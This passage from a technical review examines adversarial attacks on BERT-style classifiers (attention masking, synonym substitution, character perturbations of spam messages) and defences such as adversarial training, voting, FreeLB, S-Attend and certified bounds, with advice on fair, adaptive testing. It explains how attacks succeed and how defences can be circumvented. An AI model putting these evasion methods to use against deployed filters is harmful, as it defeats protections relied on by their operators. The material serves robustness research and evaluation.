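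| Benchmark | Limit | Masked units reported | Attack success rate | Masks tried per flipped answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DREAM | 0.01% | 5.7 | 72.7% | 81 |
| HellaSwag | 0.01% | 11.5 | 92.5% | 32 |
| ReClor | 0.01% | 19.4 | 84.9% | 48 |
| SST-2 | 1% | 9.3 | 27.4% | 451 |
| SST-2 | 0.01% | 1.0 | 6.4% | 2,173 |

On DREAM, masks of about six units flip answers more than five times as often as masks of about nine units do on SST-2, so mask size can't explain most of the gap in failure rates.

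The reported counts for the multiple-choice tasks are several times larger than the stated limit allows, but correcting them would strengthen this conclusion. Inputs have at most 128 tokens, so 0.01% of a matrix is at most 1.6 units. If the program enforced the limit, the multiple-choice masks covered one or two units per matrix, and the last row gives the right comparison, which is 72.7% for DREAM against 6.4% for SST-2.

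Longer inputs could still help the attacker by offering more units to choose from. An average DREAM matrix has about 5,700 units, compared with about 635 for SST-2. If gradients in both followed a normal distribution with the same spread, the six largest on DREAM would average about 3.4 standard deviations above the mean, and the nine largest on SST-2 about 2.5. This advantage is modest, and masking more units on SST-2 more than offsets it. The calculation is only a rough guide because real gradients are probably more uneven.

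Longer texts are no easier to attack by word replacement. The table gives Jin and colleagues' results for TextFooler against BERT-base, including those on AG News and on a set of news articles labelled as real or fake. The number of words changed is approximate because it is the average share of words changed multiplied by the average text length.

| Dataset | Average length in words | Words changed | Training items | Attack success rate |
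|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI, hypothesis | 8 | 1.5 | 570,000 | 95.5% |
| MultiNLI matched, hypothesis | 11 | 1.7 | 433,000 | 88.7% |
| MR | 20 | 3 | 9,000 | 86.6% |
| AG News | 43 | 9 | 120,000 | 86.7% |
| Yelp | 152 | 21 | 560,000 | 93.2% |
| IMDB | 215 | 13 | 25,000 | 85.0% |
| Fake news | 885 | 104 | 18,800 | 80.3% |

Adversarial perturbation flips predictions about equally often on IMDB reviews and MR sentences, even though the reviews are ten times as long. Across all seven datasets, predictions on longer texts flip slightly less often, if anything.

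TextFooler has no limit on how many words it can change, however, and this hides an effect of length. When Yang and colleagues allowed only one word to be replaced with a synonym, they could flip the prediction for most SNLI items by editing the hypothesis, but for few IMDB reviews. A limit on queries also protects long texts, because TextFooler needs between five and eight queries per word in these runs. The effect of length therefore depends mainly on how the attacker's budget is set. A fixed number of changes or queries makes long texts look robust, while a fixed percentage of words or attention units allows more changes as the text grows.

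### Lucky guesses and thin margins

A classifier that barely prefers the right answer is easy to disturb, whatever the attack changes. Liong and colleagues don't report margins, but the share of lucky guesses among the right answers can serve as a rough guide to them. If the classifier knows the answer to a share s of the items and guesses among k options on the rest, its accuracy a is s + (1 − s)/k, which rearranges to

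s = (a − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

Dividing s by a gives the share of right answers that the classifier did not get by guessing. On ReClor, s is (0.518 − 0.25)/0.75 = 0.357, so this share is 0.357/0.518, or 69%. The table compares these estimates with the results of Liong and colleagues' random masks at the 1% limit.

| Benchmark | Options | Clean accuracy | Right answers known | Flipped by random masks | Random masks per flipped answer |
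|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 2 | 93.9% | 94% | 0.6% | about 24,000 |
| DREAM | 3 | 64.7% | 73% | 61.7% | 124 |
| ReClor | 4 | 51.8% | 69% | 77.9% | 79 |
| HellaSwag | 4 | 39.6% | 49% | 88.4% | 45 |

Random masks flipped the classifier's answers more often on tasks where it answered fewer questions correctly. Failure rates on the three multiple-choice tasks follow the same order under the gradient-based attack at the 0.01% limit.

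Liong and colleagues did not make this calculation, and it is only suggestive. Four benchmarks would fall into the predicted order by chance one time in 24. Clean accuracy alone predicts the same order, and the number of answer options predicts nearly the same one. The random masks also differed in size, with reported averages of 10 units on SST-2, 565 on DREAM, 1,192 on HellaSwag and 2,123 on ReClor. Mask size would also explain most of the order, but it wrongly predicts that ReClor is more fragile than HellaSwag. Only that pair of benchmarks supports margins over mask size as the explanation.

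The guessing model is wrong if taken literally. On the multiple-choice tasks, masks flipped more right answers than lucky guessing can account for. Even if every guess flipped, masks also flipped about 47% of the answers classed as known on DREAM, 68% on ReClor and 76% on HellaSwag. On SST-2, the guessing model instead overestimates the flips, since about 6% of the right answers should have been guesses but random masks flipped only 0.6%. The estimate is more useful as a proxy for how thin the margins are across a whole task, because an answer can be better than a guess and still have a thin margin.

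Margins do not predict the results of word replacement nearly as well. By the same formula, the share of BERT-base's correct answers not due to chance was 98% on AG News, 97% on Yelp and 84% on MR. TextFooler overturned 87%, 93% and 87% of the correct answers on these datasets. On DREAM, where the share not due to chance was only 73%, TextFooler overturned 70%, a lower rate than on any of Jin and colleagues' seven datasets. The 98.5% overturned on ReClor is consistent with thin margins, but one dataset out of several is weak support.

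The classifier may resist TextFooler on DREAM because TextFooler replaces words with synonyms, and many DREAM answers depend on numbers, times and names, which have few synonyms. BERT-Attack can swap one number for another, which may be part of the reason it overturned 94% of the same classifier's answers. If so, the classifier's resistance to TextFooler comes from DREAM's vocabulary and not from better understanding.

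Experiments on individual texts also suggest that margins don't explain everything. In *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks*, Raina and Gales (2023) tried to predict which texts an attack would flip, using two datasets, four models and four attacks, and found that the model's uncertainty about a text was not enough to separate vulnerable texts from robust ones. In *Identifying Adversarially Attackable and Robust Samples* (2023), they also found that uncertainty was a poor guide to an image's distance from the decision boundary, the point at which the model's answer changes. A text may have a wide margin and still contain one word whose replacement eliminates that margin.

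Jin and colleagues observe that more accurate models are generally harder to attack. This does not settle whether margins explain the differences in failure rates, because they compared BERT-base with older networks on the same datasets, and those models differed in much besides accuracy. *Sibylvariant Transformations for Robust Text Classification* (2022) tested sentiment classifiers trained on ten examples per class, with various kinds of artificially altered text added. The additions raised accuracy by 5% on average but did not make the classifiers more robust to three attacks. The correlation between accuracy and robustness was −0.28, which is weak but opposite in sign to what Jin and colleagues' observation would suggest.

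### The amount of training data

ReClor's small training set may also help explain why classifiers trained on it are fragile. *It Is All About Data* (2023), a survey of 57 papers, reports that a model needs more training examples to be both accurate and robust than to be accurate alone. It needs still more when each input has many features, as a long passage does.

Jin and colleagues' datasets show the reverse pattern. TextFooler succeeds most often on SNLI and Yelp, which have the largest training sets, and least often on fake news, which has the second smallest. The rank correlation between training set size and attack success is about 0.9 on a scale from −1 to 1. This doesn't show that training data makes classifiers fragile, because the two inference datasets happen to be very large, and their hypotheses are so short that one replacement often changes the meaning. Yet the correlation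 is as strong as the one between lucky guesses and random masks and rests on more datasets, which is a reason to be cautious about an ordering of four benchmarks.

The effect of data volume may be small. In *The Impact of Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, which studied image models, ten times as much data lowered attack success by about 3.2% on average, while a model ten times as large lowered it by about 13.4%. SNLI has 63 times as many training items as MR, which at that rate for data would lower attack success by only about 6%. However, results from image models may not apply to text classifiers.

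### Features of a dataset that predict robustness

Dang, Le and Le (2024), in *A Curious Case of Searching for the Correlation between Training Data*, tested the influence of training data more systematically. They wanted to predict a classifier's robustness from its training texts before fine-tuning or attacking it.

They started with nine collections of labelled text, including news, reviews, encyclopedia entries, tweets and banking questions. From these they drew 500 small datasets, with about 900 training texts each. They fine-tuned a model on each one, attacked it with TextFooler, BERT-Attack, PWWS and the misspelling program DeepWordBug, and averaged the four success rates. They also computed 13 features of each dataset:

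- how the texts spread out as sentence vectors, measured by the mean distance between classes, two indices of class separation, the number of natural clusters, and an index of how distinct those clusters are
- the labels, measured by the number of classes and by the skewness and peakedness of their distribution
- the error rate of a small character-based network trained on the same texts
- the average, minimum and maximum number of tokens per text, and the number of unique tokens in the dataset

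Dang and colleagues then trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict attack success from the features. For BERT, its average error was 3.7 percentage points on new samples from collections used in training, where it explained 90% of the variation, and 4.5 points on other collections, where it explained 89%. A forest trained on results from three other models still explained 81% of the variation in BERT's. So the dataset accounts for much of the variation in robustness, at least among related models.

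Attacks succeeded more often on datasets with more classes, fewer unique tokens and better separated classes. The last result is counterintuitive, but well separated classes may let a classifier rely on a few telling words, which an attacker can then replace. Dang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

Some of the clear patterns are the same measurement twice. Fisher's ratio, one of the separation indices, is the spread between classes divided by the spread within them. The usual Calinski-Harabasz index is the same ratio adjusted for the number of texts N and classes K. Dang and colleagues print it upside down:

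CHI = (spread within / spread between) × (N − K)/(K − 1)

With this formula, Fisher's ratio, N and K determine the Calinski-Harabasz index. The formula also explains why their results associate robustness with both a high index and a low Fisher's ratio, which would contradict each other by the usual definition. They argue that having more classes makes a model less robust because the classes overlap more, but elsewhere they find that less separation goes with more robustness.

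The evidence for the predictions' high accuracy is also narrow, because the 500 datasets come from only nine collections and samples from one collection resemble each other. On unseen collections, linear regression explained 87% of the variation in BERT's results, but gradient boosting, another method based on decision trees, explained only 39%. This gap suggests that the outcome depends on which collections are used for testing. The researchers also didn't change one feature while holding the others fixed, so the results don't show that adding unique tokens, for example, would make a classifier safer.

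None of the nine collections consists of sentence pairs or multiple-choice questions. The finding about the number of classes resembles the order of the four benchmarks under masking, from two options to four, but a ReClor option is not a class. Dang and colleagues' predictor can't explain why ReClor is more fragile than SST-2, though it can help someone choose between two sets of labelled reviews. Averages over a dataset also hide differences between its examples. *Characterizing the Impacts of Instances on Robustness* (Zheng, Xi and colleagues, 2023) reports that some training examples contribute more to robustness than others, and that making good use of them is a promising way to build robust models.

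### What the model learned before

Failure rates on the same task can differ depending on what the classifier learned earlier. Turbal, Mazur and colleagues (2025), in *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning*, fine-tuned BERT-base to detect gender bias, political bias or hate speech, using 600 training texts for each task. They compared these classifiers with versions first trained on one of the other two tasks, using 12,000 texts. The table shows results averaged over TextFooler and A2T, a word-replacement attack that uses the model's gradients.

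| Target task | Accuracy, one stage | Accuracy, two stages | Attack success, one stage | Attack success, two stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender bias | 76.8% | 77.8% | 43.6% | 55.8% |
| Political bias | 69.0% | 67.0% | 47.0% | 51.6% |
| Hate speech | 77.5% | 78.7% | 49.0% | 51.5% |

Attack success rose in 91.7% of BERT-base's training sequences, which matches 11 of 12 combinations of earlier task, target task and attack. For gender bias, accuracy rose by one point and attack success by 12. The 12-point increase equals most of the gap between MR and DREAM under TextFooler, although the task and architecture stayed the same. BERT-large was less affected, with changes of −0.5 to 2.8 points.

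*Adversarial Robustness of Open-source Text Classification Models and Fine-Tuning Chains* (2024) found the same tendency in ten pairs of models, each a published classifier and a model fine-tuned from it. Across six attacks and four datasets, the fine-tuned model was less robust than the original in all eight pairs with the BERT architecture, by 16.84% on average and by more than 30% in two cases. It was more robust in the two Electra pairs. Electra is pretrained to detect words that another model has replaced, which may help against attacks that replace words, but two pairs are too few to tell.

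A classifier downloaded from a public collection may have been fine-tuned on something else before its current task, without its user knowing. If one task's classifier started from plain BERT-base and another's from an already fine-tuned model, part of the difference in their failure rates may come from the starting models rather than the tasks.

### Labels that damaged text falls back on

Attacks can often change one label to another much more easily than the reverse. Jin and colleagues found it easy to make a classifier label real news as fake but much harder to make it label fake news as real. They suggest this explains why the attack success rate was unusually low on the fake-news dataset.

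Neerudu and colleagues' results seem to include a similar case. Changing characters cut BERT-base's score on MRPC from 83.1% to about 36% (0.43 of the original). In about two-thirds of MRPC's pairs, the two sentences mean the same thing, so a classifier that labeled every pair as different would score about 33%. The misspellings probably led the classifier to label most pairs as different. Hao and colleagues' trigger words also hurt performance far more on entailments and paraphrases than on the other classes.

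A task's overall failure rate depends on its mix of labels. Suppose an attack overturns 95% of correctly identified entailments and 60% of other correct answers. If entailments make up half of the correct answers, the failure rate is 77.5%. If they make up a fifth, it is 67%, even though the classifier is no more robust on either group. This effect does not arise in multiple-choice tasks, because the right answer can be any of the options.

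In the extreme case, the classifier gives the fallback label even on unperturbed text. On WNLI, a small GLUE task about what a pronoun refers to, BERT-base had a robustness score of 1.00 under all eight of Neerudu and colleagues' perturbations, and its accuracy stayed at 65.1%. A classifier that gave every item the same label would produce this result, and its task would rank first for robustness.

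### Comparing tasks fairly

A raw difference in failure rates between tasks mixes the effects of margins, the number of options, length and the attacker's budget. Comparing answers with similar margins shows how much this mixing can matter. In the invented example below, an attack succeeds at nearly the same rate on two tasks within each margin group, but the four-option questions have many more answers with small margins.

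| | Sentiment | Four-option questions |
|---|---|---|
| Share of right answers with thin margins | 10% | 60% |
| Attack success on thin margins | 50% | 55% |
| Attack success on wide margins | 5% | 8% |
| Overall attack success | 9.5% | 36.2% |
| Attack success if half the margins were thin | 27.5% | 31.5% |

The raw gap in failure rates between the two tasks is 27 points. Giving both tasks the same mix of margins reduces it to four points, which margins don't explain. The following procedure applies the same idea to the other differences between the tasks.

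1. Start every classifier from the same copy of plain BERT-base, and match the number of training steps as well as the number of passes through the data. In *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT* (2020), researchers trained BERT on 1,000 examples from each of three tasks, with 25 random seeds. Three passes left many failed runs, but training for as many steps as the full dataset would have taken brought the variation between runs almost back to normal.

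2. Train at least five classifiers per task and report the spread. Morris and colleagues trained five models on each dataset when they tested a defence, and robustness varied considerably between random starts and even between passes through the data. Leave out any classifier that is close to chance or gives nearly everything the same label. Gidatkar and colleagues' BERT-base, with 48% accuracy on a two-class task, would fail this check.

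3. Reduce every question to two options, the correct one and the wrong one with the highest score. BERT-base scores each option separately, so this needs no retraining and leaves the margin unchanged. It does remove the other wrong options, any of which might have overtaken the correct one during an attack.

4. Compare items of similar length. SST-2 and ReClor do not overlap at all in Liong and colleagues' data, where the longest SST-2 input has 55 tokens and the shortest ReClor input about 67. Longer reviews from Yelp or IMDB can stand in for SST-2. DREAM and HellaSwag both have some inputs short enough to compare with SST-2 directly.

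5. Group the right answers by margin, using the difference between scores before the softmax. A gap in probability means different things with different numbers of options. Probabilities of 60% and 40% are 20 points apart, as are 40% and 20%, but the differences in score are 0.41 and 0.69. Small datasets allow only a few groups. ReClor's 259 right answers make four groups of about 65, and a success rate near 50% in one of them is uncertain by about 12 points either way.

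6. Give the attacker the same budget on every task. For masks, fix the number of units and the number of tries, then repeat the test with a fixed percentage of units. For words, limit both the replacements and the queries, and report success at several limits, since one limit may favour short texts and another long ones.

7. Make the same number of random changes to the same items. Longer training can stretch all of a classifier's scores without making its answers more stable, so equal margins may not be equally safe. If random changes flip many more answers on one task even after matching, the margins are not yet comparable.

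8. Check on every task that the altered texts keep their right answers, and give separate success rates for each label where the labels are fixed. Then weight the margin groups equally across tasks, as in the table, and report the raw and matched rates together.

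## Hardening a classifier and testing it again

A defence changes a classifier's training, or the way it computes an answer, to make attacks fail more often. Several defences for BERT-base seem to restore nearly all the accuracy lost to word replacement, but the strength of that evidence depends on how the researchers attacked the defended model.

In a static test, the tester runs the defended model on texts altered to fool another model, usually the undefended classifier. In an adaptive test, the tester attacks the defended model from scratch, so the search can find that model's own weak points. Static tests measure robustness to attackers who reuse old texts, but not to attackers who can query the defended model. Texts altered to fool one model often fail to fool others, as Jin and colleagues found on IMDB.

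### Training on altered texts

The simplest defence is to attack the classifier on its own training set, add the successful altered texts with their original labels, and train again. Hauser and colleagues did this with TextFooler, which produced 103,026 altered texts for AG News and 179,335 for Yelp. When they attacked the new classifiers from scratch, TextFooler's success rate fell from 85.0% to 56.2% on AG News but rose from 90.5% to 95.1% on Yelp. Hauser and colleagues suggest that the Yelp texts were weaker training material because the attack had changed a smaller share of their words (16% on average, against 24% on AG News).

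A more thorough version generates new attacks against the classifier's current weights throughout training. This is slow, so Hauser and colleagues also designed a faster method that imitates an attack without running one. It processes each batch of training texts as follows.

1. Use gradients to find the most important 40% of the words in each text, leaving out stop words.
2. For each of these words, list every word whose vector has a cosine similarity above 0.5.
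3. Draw a replacement at random, with probability proportional to 1 minus the similarity. Candidates with similarities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6 would have probabilities of 12.5%, 37.5% and 50%. This favours distant substitutes, as real attacks do.
4. Train on the altered batch and the original batch together.

The table compares the methods under fresh TextFooler attacks.

| Training | AG News: clean accuracy | Attack success | Hours | Yelp: clean accuracy | Attack success | Hours |
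|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.6% | 85.0% | 0.3 | 97.3% | 90.5% | 0.5 |
| One set of altered texts | 94.3% | 56.2% | 45 | 96.7% | 95.1% | 57 |
| New attacks throughout | 92.8% | 34.5% | 160 | 95.9% | 59.5% | 108 |
| Random substitutions | 94.8% | 52.4% | 5.6 | 97.1% | 29.8% | 9.1 |

Random substitution did best on Yelp, although Hauser and colleagues stopped the slower method there before it had finished improving.

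Training on altered texts lowered clean accuracy much more on the multiple-choice tasks. When Liong and colleagues added texts from TextFooler, BERT-base's clean accuracy fell from 64.7% to 57.4% on DREAM and from 51.8% to 47.8% on ReClor. Texts from BERT-Attack lowered it to 55.7% and 47.4%. Wrong labels may be part of the reason. If an attack changes a fact that the answer depends on, training with the original label trains the classifier to give a wrong answer.

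### Voting over random rewrites

Hauser and colleagues added a second step that runs when the classifier is in use. It makes eight versions of each incoming text, replacing a random 40% of the words other than stop words with similar ones. It then adds up the class scores from all the versions and chooses the class with the highest total. An altered text often depends on an exact combination of words to fool the classifier, so further random changes tend to restore the right answer.

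With both augmented training and voting, TextFooler's success rate was 3.9% on AG News and 4.4% on Yelp, and clean accuracy fell by less than one percentage point on each. Voting works well only with the augmented training. On an AG News classifier trained without it, voting lowered clean accuracy from 94.6% to 87.9%.

TextFooler attacked the classifier without voting, and the researchers applied voting only to the finished texts, so these low success rates do not come from an adaptive test of the whole system. The researchers acknowledge that a real attacker would face both steps together, and expect the attack to remain difficult because random answers give the search less guidance. But because the answers are random, an attacker could also resubmit the same text until the system gets it wrong. The defence also used the attack's similarity threshold, which a defender would not normally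 know.

### Noise on embeddings: FreeLB and CreAT

FreeLB trains the classifier on embeddings with a small amount of harmful noise. The aim is to find weights θ that keep the loss low even under the worst noise δ of limited size:

min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(X + δ, y; θ) ]

Here X holds the token embeddings, y is the correct label and L is the loss. For each batch, the program starts with random noise and adjusts it to increase the loss, using a few steps of projected gradient descent. It then updates the classifier with the weight gradients collected over those steps. Each backward pass provides gradients for both the noise and the weights, which saves computation.

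CreAT also adds noise to the embeddings, but selects noise that pushes the encoder's contextual vectors away from their usual values as well as raising the loss. The classifier thus learns to handle disturbed representations too.

Neither method needs a synonym list or an attack program, but a real substitute may lie much further from the original word than the noise reaches. *ProTransformer* (Hou, Gao and colleagues, 2024) compared several defences on AG News. FreeLB raised BERT's accuracy under TextFooler from 19.7% to 38.0% and left clean accuracy at 94.2%, but the attack still succeeded on 59.5% of the items it tried.

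### Masking attention during training: ASA and S-Attend

Adversarial Self-Attention, or ASA, is the method of Wu and colleagues for training BERT together with an adversary that masks attention units. In each layer, two extra learned projections produce a second matrix of scores, which the program converts into a mask. The model makes one prediction without the masks, p, and one with them, p_μ. The classifier learns to minimise

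L_task + D(p, p_μ)

where L_task is the ordinary loss and D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the two predictions differ. The adversary learns to maximise

D(p, p_μ) − τ × (number of masked units)

so it looks for the few units whose removal changes the prediction most. A gradient reversal layer flips the sign of the gradient on its way to the adversary, which lets one backward pass train both sides. Wu and colleagues print a plus sign before τ, but they describe the term as a penalty and find that a lower τ leads to more masking, so the minus sign is probably what they meant.

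The tests of ASA used three datasets built to be hard for such models: ANLI, PAWS-QQP and HellaSwag. ANLI contains inference items that people wrote to fool classifiers, and PAWS-QQP contains question pairs that share most of their words but may differ in meaning. Scores are accuracies averaged over five runs.

| Test set | Ordinary | ASA | Random masking | FreeLB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANLI | 48.0% | 50.4% | – | – |
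| PAWS-QQP | 81.7% | 87.7% | 86.1% | 86.3% |
| HellaSwag | 39.7% | 40.8% | 40.5% | 39.6% |

Most of the benefit came from masking, not the adversary. Random masking achieved 4.4 of the 6.0 points gained on PAWS-QQP and 0.8 of the 1.1 gained on HellaSwag. The remaining differences are about as large as the spread between runs. All three datasets are also fixed, so the gains are evidence of better accuracy on difficult items, not of resistance to attacks on the ASA model.

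S-Attend, which Liong and colleagues developed alongside HackAttend, trains the classifier without an adversary. During training it switches off attention units at random in every head, with a probability of 10%, 20% or 50%, and it needs no extra gradient steps or stored masks.

### S-Attend's results on ReClor and DREAM

Liong and colleagues compared S-Attend with the other training methods. In the table, TF is accuracy under TextFooler and BA is accuracy under BERT-Attack.

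| Training | ReClor: clean | TF | BA | DREAM: clean | TF | BA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 51.8% | 0.8% | 2.0% | 64.7% | 19.3% | 3.8% |
| With TextFooler texts | 47.8% | 47.4% | 47.8% | 57.4% | 55.6% | 54.1% |
| With BERT-Attack texts | 47.4% | 47.0% | 46.6% | 55.7% | 51.9% | 52.5% |
| FreeLB | 50.4% | 50.2% | 49.6% | 65.1% | 56.2% | 55.1% |
| CreAT | 49.0% | 46.6% | 48.0% | 65.0% | 55.1% | 55.2% |
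| S-Attend, 10% | 48.6% | 47.4% | 47.8% | 63.2% | 54.2% | 52.8% |
| S-Attend, 20% | 51.0% | 50.0% | 49.6% | 64.4% | 54.6% | 53.7% |
| S-Attend, 50% | 52.8% | 51.4% | 51.2% | 63.0% | 53.0% | 52.8% |

S-Attend's lead on ReClor is too small to mean much. The development set has 500 questions, consistent with every ReClor score in the table being a multiple of 0.2%. The best S-Attend model therefore beats FreeLB by 1.2 points (six questions) under TextFooler and 1.6 points (eight questions) under BERT-Attack. For two independent samples of this size, the standard error of the difference is about 3.2 points.

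A paired comparison is more sensitive because both models answered the same questions, but an eight-question lead would be statistically significant only if one model was right and the other wrong on at most about 12 of the 500 questions. Two separately trained classifiers that each get half the questions wrong almost certainly differ on many more. Liong and colleagues also used these same questions to choose the best of three masking rates. At a rate of 10%, S-Attend is behind FreeLB under both attacks, and at 20% it is 0.2 points behind under one and level under the other.

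On DREAM, FreeLB beats the best S-Attend model by 1.6 points under TextFooler and 1.4 under BERT-Attack, but CreAT beats FreeLB by 0.1 points under BERT-Attack. The development set has about 2,040 questions, so the difference between two models has a standard error of about 1.6 points if their results are treated as independent samples. The results don't establish a ranking of the three methods on either task.

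A larger problem is that these figures almost certainly come from a static test. Liong and colleagues describe them as accuracy on "adversarial augmented test sets", which suggests one fixed set of altered texts per attack. The numbers fit that reading. If the test were adaptive, TextFooler would have overturned only one of FreeLB's 252 correct answers on ReClor, even though it overturned 255 of the ordinary classifier's 259 and fooled FreeLB on most AG News items. The model trained on TextFooler's texts also loses no accuracy under BERT-Attack. Readers can check this in the released code, since an adaptive test would have to query the defended model during the search.

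If the test was static, it lacked an essential control, a second ordinary BERT-base fine-tuned from a different random start. That model might also do well on the altered texts, just as BERT-Large lost little accuracy on RACE questions altered to fool RoBERTa. Some ReClor questions may not have been altered, because attack programs skip items the victim already gets wrong. If those questions stayed in the test set, about 48% of the set was original text.

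The results are much less favourable under HackAttend, which masks attention units using the gradients of the model it attacks. The table shows its success rates at two limits on the share of units masked.

| Training | ReClor, 1% | ReClor, 0.1% | DREAM, 1% | DREAM, 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100.0% | 99.6% | 98.9% | 91.2% |
| S-Attend | 100.0% | 87.1% | 97.5% | 85.1% |
| CreAT | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 90.0% |
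| FreeLB | 100.0% | 100.0% | 98.9% | 88.3% |

At 1%, every defended model loses at least 97% of its correct answers. S-Attend helps somewhat at 0.1%, as expected of a model trained on masked attention. But if the ReClor result is for the version with 52.8% clean accuracy, that version still answers only about 34 of 500 questions correctly under attack.

### Changing attention in a finished classifier

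Some defences alter how attention works without retraining the model. Hou and colleagues start from the fact that an attention head's output z, the weighted sum of the value vectors v_j, is also the point that minimises

Σ_j a_j ‖v_j − z‖²

where a_j are the attention weights. Squaring the distances gives distant vectors a strong pull on z. If an attacker replaces one word and its value vector moves far away, the output moves with it. ProTransformer uses a penalty that stops growing beyond a distance γ. It starts from the ordinary output and repeats two steps, normally three times:

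w_j = max(1/‖v_j − z‖ − 1/γ, 0)

z = Σ_j a_j w_j v_j / Σ_j a_j w_j

Suppose three tokens have equal attention weights and the values 0, 1 and 10. Ordinary attention outputs their average, 3.67. With γ = 4, the third value is too far from that average and gets a weight of zero. The output becomes 0.85 after one round and 0.89 after three.

On AG News, this change raised BERT's accuracy under TextFooler from 19.7% to 39.2%, about the same as FreeLB achieved by retraining. Clean accuracy fell by one point, and the time per text rose from 6.1 to 14.3 milliseconds. Combining the change with training on attacked texts raised accuracy under attack to 56.8%, compared with 42.1% for that training alone. The method could discard a legitimate but unusual word, which is a risk when a review's sentiment depends on one striking word.

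Shen, Pu and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the Robustness of Transformer-based Large Language Models with Dynamic Attention*, found more direct evidence that word replacement works partly by misdirecting attention. When they took TextFooler texts that had fooled a fine-tuned classifier and substituted the attention matrices from the original texts, the classifier got 90.6% of them right. This substitution can't serve as a defence, because a defender doesn't have the original text.

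Their defence instead masks or weakens the tokens that receive the most attention. They found that doing this to a fixed number of tokens did not lower the attack success rate and only made the attack use more queries, so they vary the number between layers and runs. Like voting, this means the classifier can give different answers to the same input, so a test has to run each input more than once.

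### Bounds that certify robustness

A certified bound can prove that no successful attack exists, which a failed attack can't. The defender lists the allowed substitutes for each word and draws a box around their embeddings. Interval bound propagation then computes, layer by layer, lower and upper bounds on each value in the network for all inputs in the box. If the lower bound on the margin is above zero, no combination of the listed substitutes can change the answer.

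Growth-bound methods, a development of 2025 and 2026, bound the network's rate of change instead. If G_j is the most that the margin can change per unit of change in input number j, anywhere in the box, and r_j is the largest change allowed in that number, then

fall in the margin ≤ Σ_j G_j r_j

Suppose a review has a margin of 0.8 and three replaceable words. By this formula, replacing them can lower the margin by at most 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2. The total is 0.7, which is less than the margin, so the answer is safe. A fourth word that could lower the margin by 0.2 would bring the total to 0.9, and the certificate would fail. There might still be no successful attack, because the worst cases for the four words may never occur together. Training can add the bound to the loss so that the classifier becomes less sensitive to each word.

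These bounds become loose in deep networks, which is the main difficulty for BERT-base. If each layer's bound were twice as large as necessary, the bound after 12 layers would be 4,096 times as large as necessary. Hauser and colleagues wrote in 2021 that interval methods did not scale to large models and datasets, and Shen and colleagues add that certified training lowers ordinary accuracy and can yield trivial bounds. A certificate also covers only the listed substitutes, so it does not protect against misspellings or unlisted synonyms.

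### How a small attack budget flatters a defence

Even an adaptive test can make a defence look much better than it is if the attack stops too early. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, February 2026) showed this with a BERT-base retriever, which ranks passages by their relevance to a search query. The attack edits an irrelevant passage until it ranks first. It inserts, deletes and swaps characters, and duplicates, deletes and swaps words.

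They compared an ordinary retriever with one trained to resist these edits, using a smaller and a larger search. The smaller one kept eight versions of the passage, tried eight changes to each, and ran for up to 128 steps. The larger one kept 16 versions, tried 16 changes to each, and ran for up to 512 steps.

| Search | Maximum candidates tested | Success, ordinary | Success, hardened |
|---|---|---|---|
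| Smaller | 8,192 | 72.2% | 9.3% |
| Larger | 131,072 | 99.7% | 78.0% |

Training appears to prevent 87% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed with the smaller budget, and 22% with the larger one. It also raises the average number of steps in an attack from 63 to 263, but most attacks with the larger budget still succeed eventually.

The result doesn't transfer directly to classifiers, because this attacker can turn an irrelevant passage into nonsense and it will still be irrelevant. But even the smaller search is far larger than those used in most tests of BERT classifiers. This is partly because TextFooler stops when it runs out of words to replace, so a larger budget would also require a different search method.

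### Training on one kind of perturbation and testing on another

A defender can't train on every possible attack. In *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (September 2026), Salman, Islam and colleagues measured how much training on a few kinds of perturbation helps against others. They fine-tuned BERT to detect spam text messages, then retrained it on spam altered in only two ways, by inserting visible letters or invisible characters. They trained another version on all nine kinds of perturbation. The table shows the share of altered spam messages that each version caught.

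| Change to the message | No altered training texts | Trained on two kinds | Trained on all nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters inserted (used in training) | 96.9% | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| Invisible characters (used in training) | 94.9% | 98.7% | 94.6% |
| Spaces inserted | 94.1% | 96.4% | 98.7% |
| Letters deleted | 95.2% | 98.5% | 98.7% |
| Letters swapped | 95.9% | 99.2% | 99.5% |
| Similar-looking characters, such as 0 for o | 96.4% | 99.5% | 99.2% |
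| Words replaced | 97.2% | 99.2% | 98.9% |
| Text order reversed by control characters | 86.5% | 94.2% | 98.2% |
| Letters from other alphabets | 41.3% | 79.7% | 99.5% |

Salman and colleagues conclude that robustness transfers well within a family of perturbations but poorly to letters from other alphabets, such as a Cyrillic "а" in place of a Latin "a". The remaining gap to full training is at most 2.3 points for the five related perturbations, but 19.8 points for letters from other alphabets.

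The contrast is partly due to the starting points. Ordinary BERT already caught at least 94% of the messages with related changes, so it had little room to improve. Training on the two other kinds of change achieved 66% of the gain from full training for foreign letters (38.4 of 58.2 points) and half for inserted spaces (2.3 of 4.6 points). Training therefore carried over to foreign letters better than the gap suggests, but the classifier still missed a fifth of those messages.

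This was a static test, using messages altered in advance. They came from a set of about 300, so a difference of 0.3 points is one message. Salman and colleagues also give conflicting accounts of whether the examples used to train the version on all nine kinds came from the training or the test data. If they came from the test data, the scores in the last column may be too high.

In adaptive tests, Tamber and colleagues found that robustness to one attack transferred much less to others. Training their retriever at medium strength against simple edits to characters and words raised the average number of steps that attack took from 63 to 161. For an attack that replaces words with a language model's suggestions, as BERT-Attack does, the number rose only from 34 to 39, and every attack still succeeded. The same training barely helped against inserting an unrelated sentence into a relevant passage,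 which raised the passage's score in 29.5% of cases, compared with 31.2% before. Training on inserted sentences lowered this rate to 10.2% but did almost nothing against the other attacks.

### A retesting procedure

1. Test the complete system that users will meet, including any spelling correction, voting or random masking. Attacking the classifier alone and adding the other parts afterwards is a static test of those parts.

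2. Train the ordinary and defended versions from at least five random starts each. Choose settings such as the masking rate on separate data, not on the items used for the final comparison.

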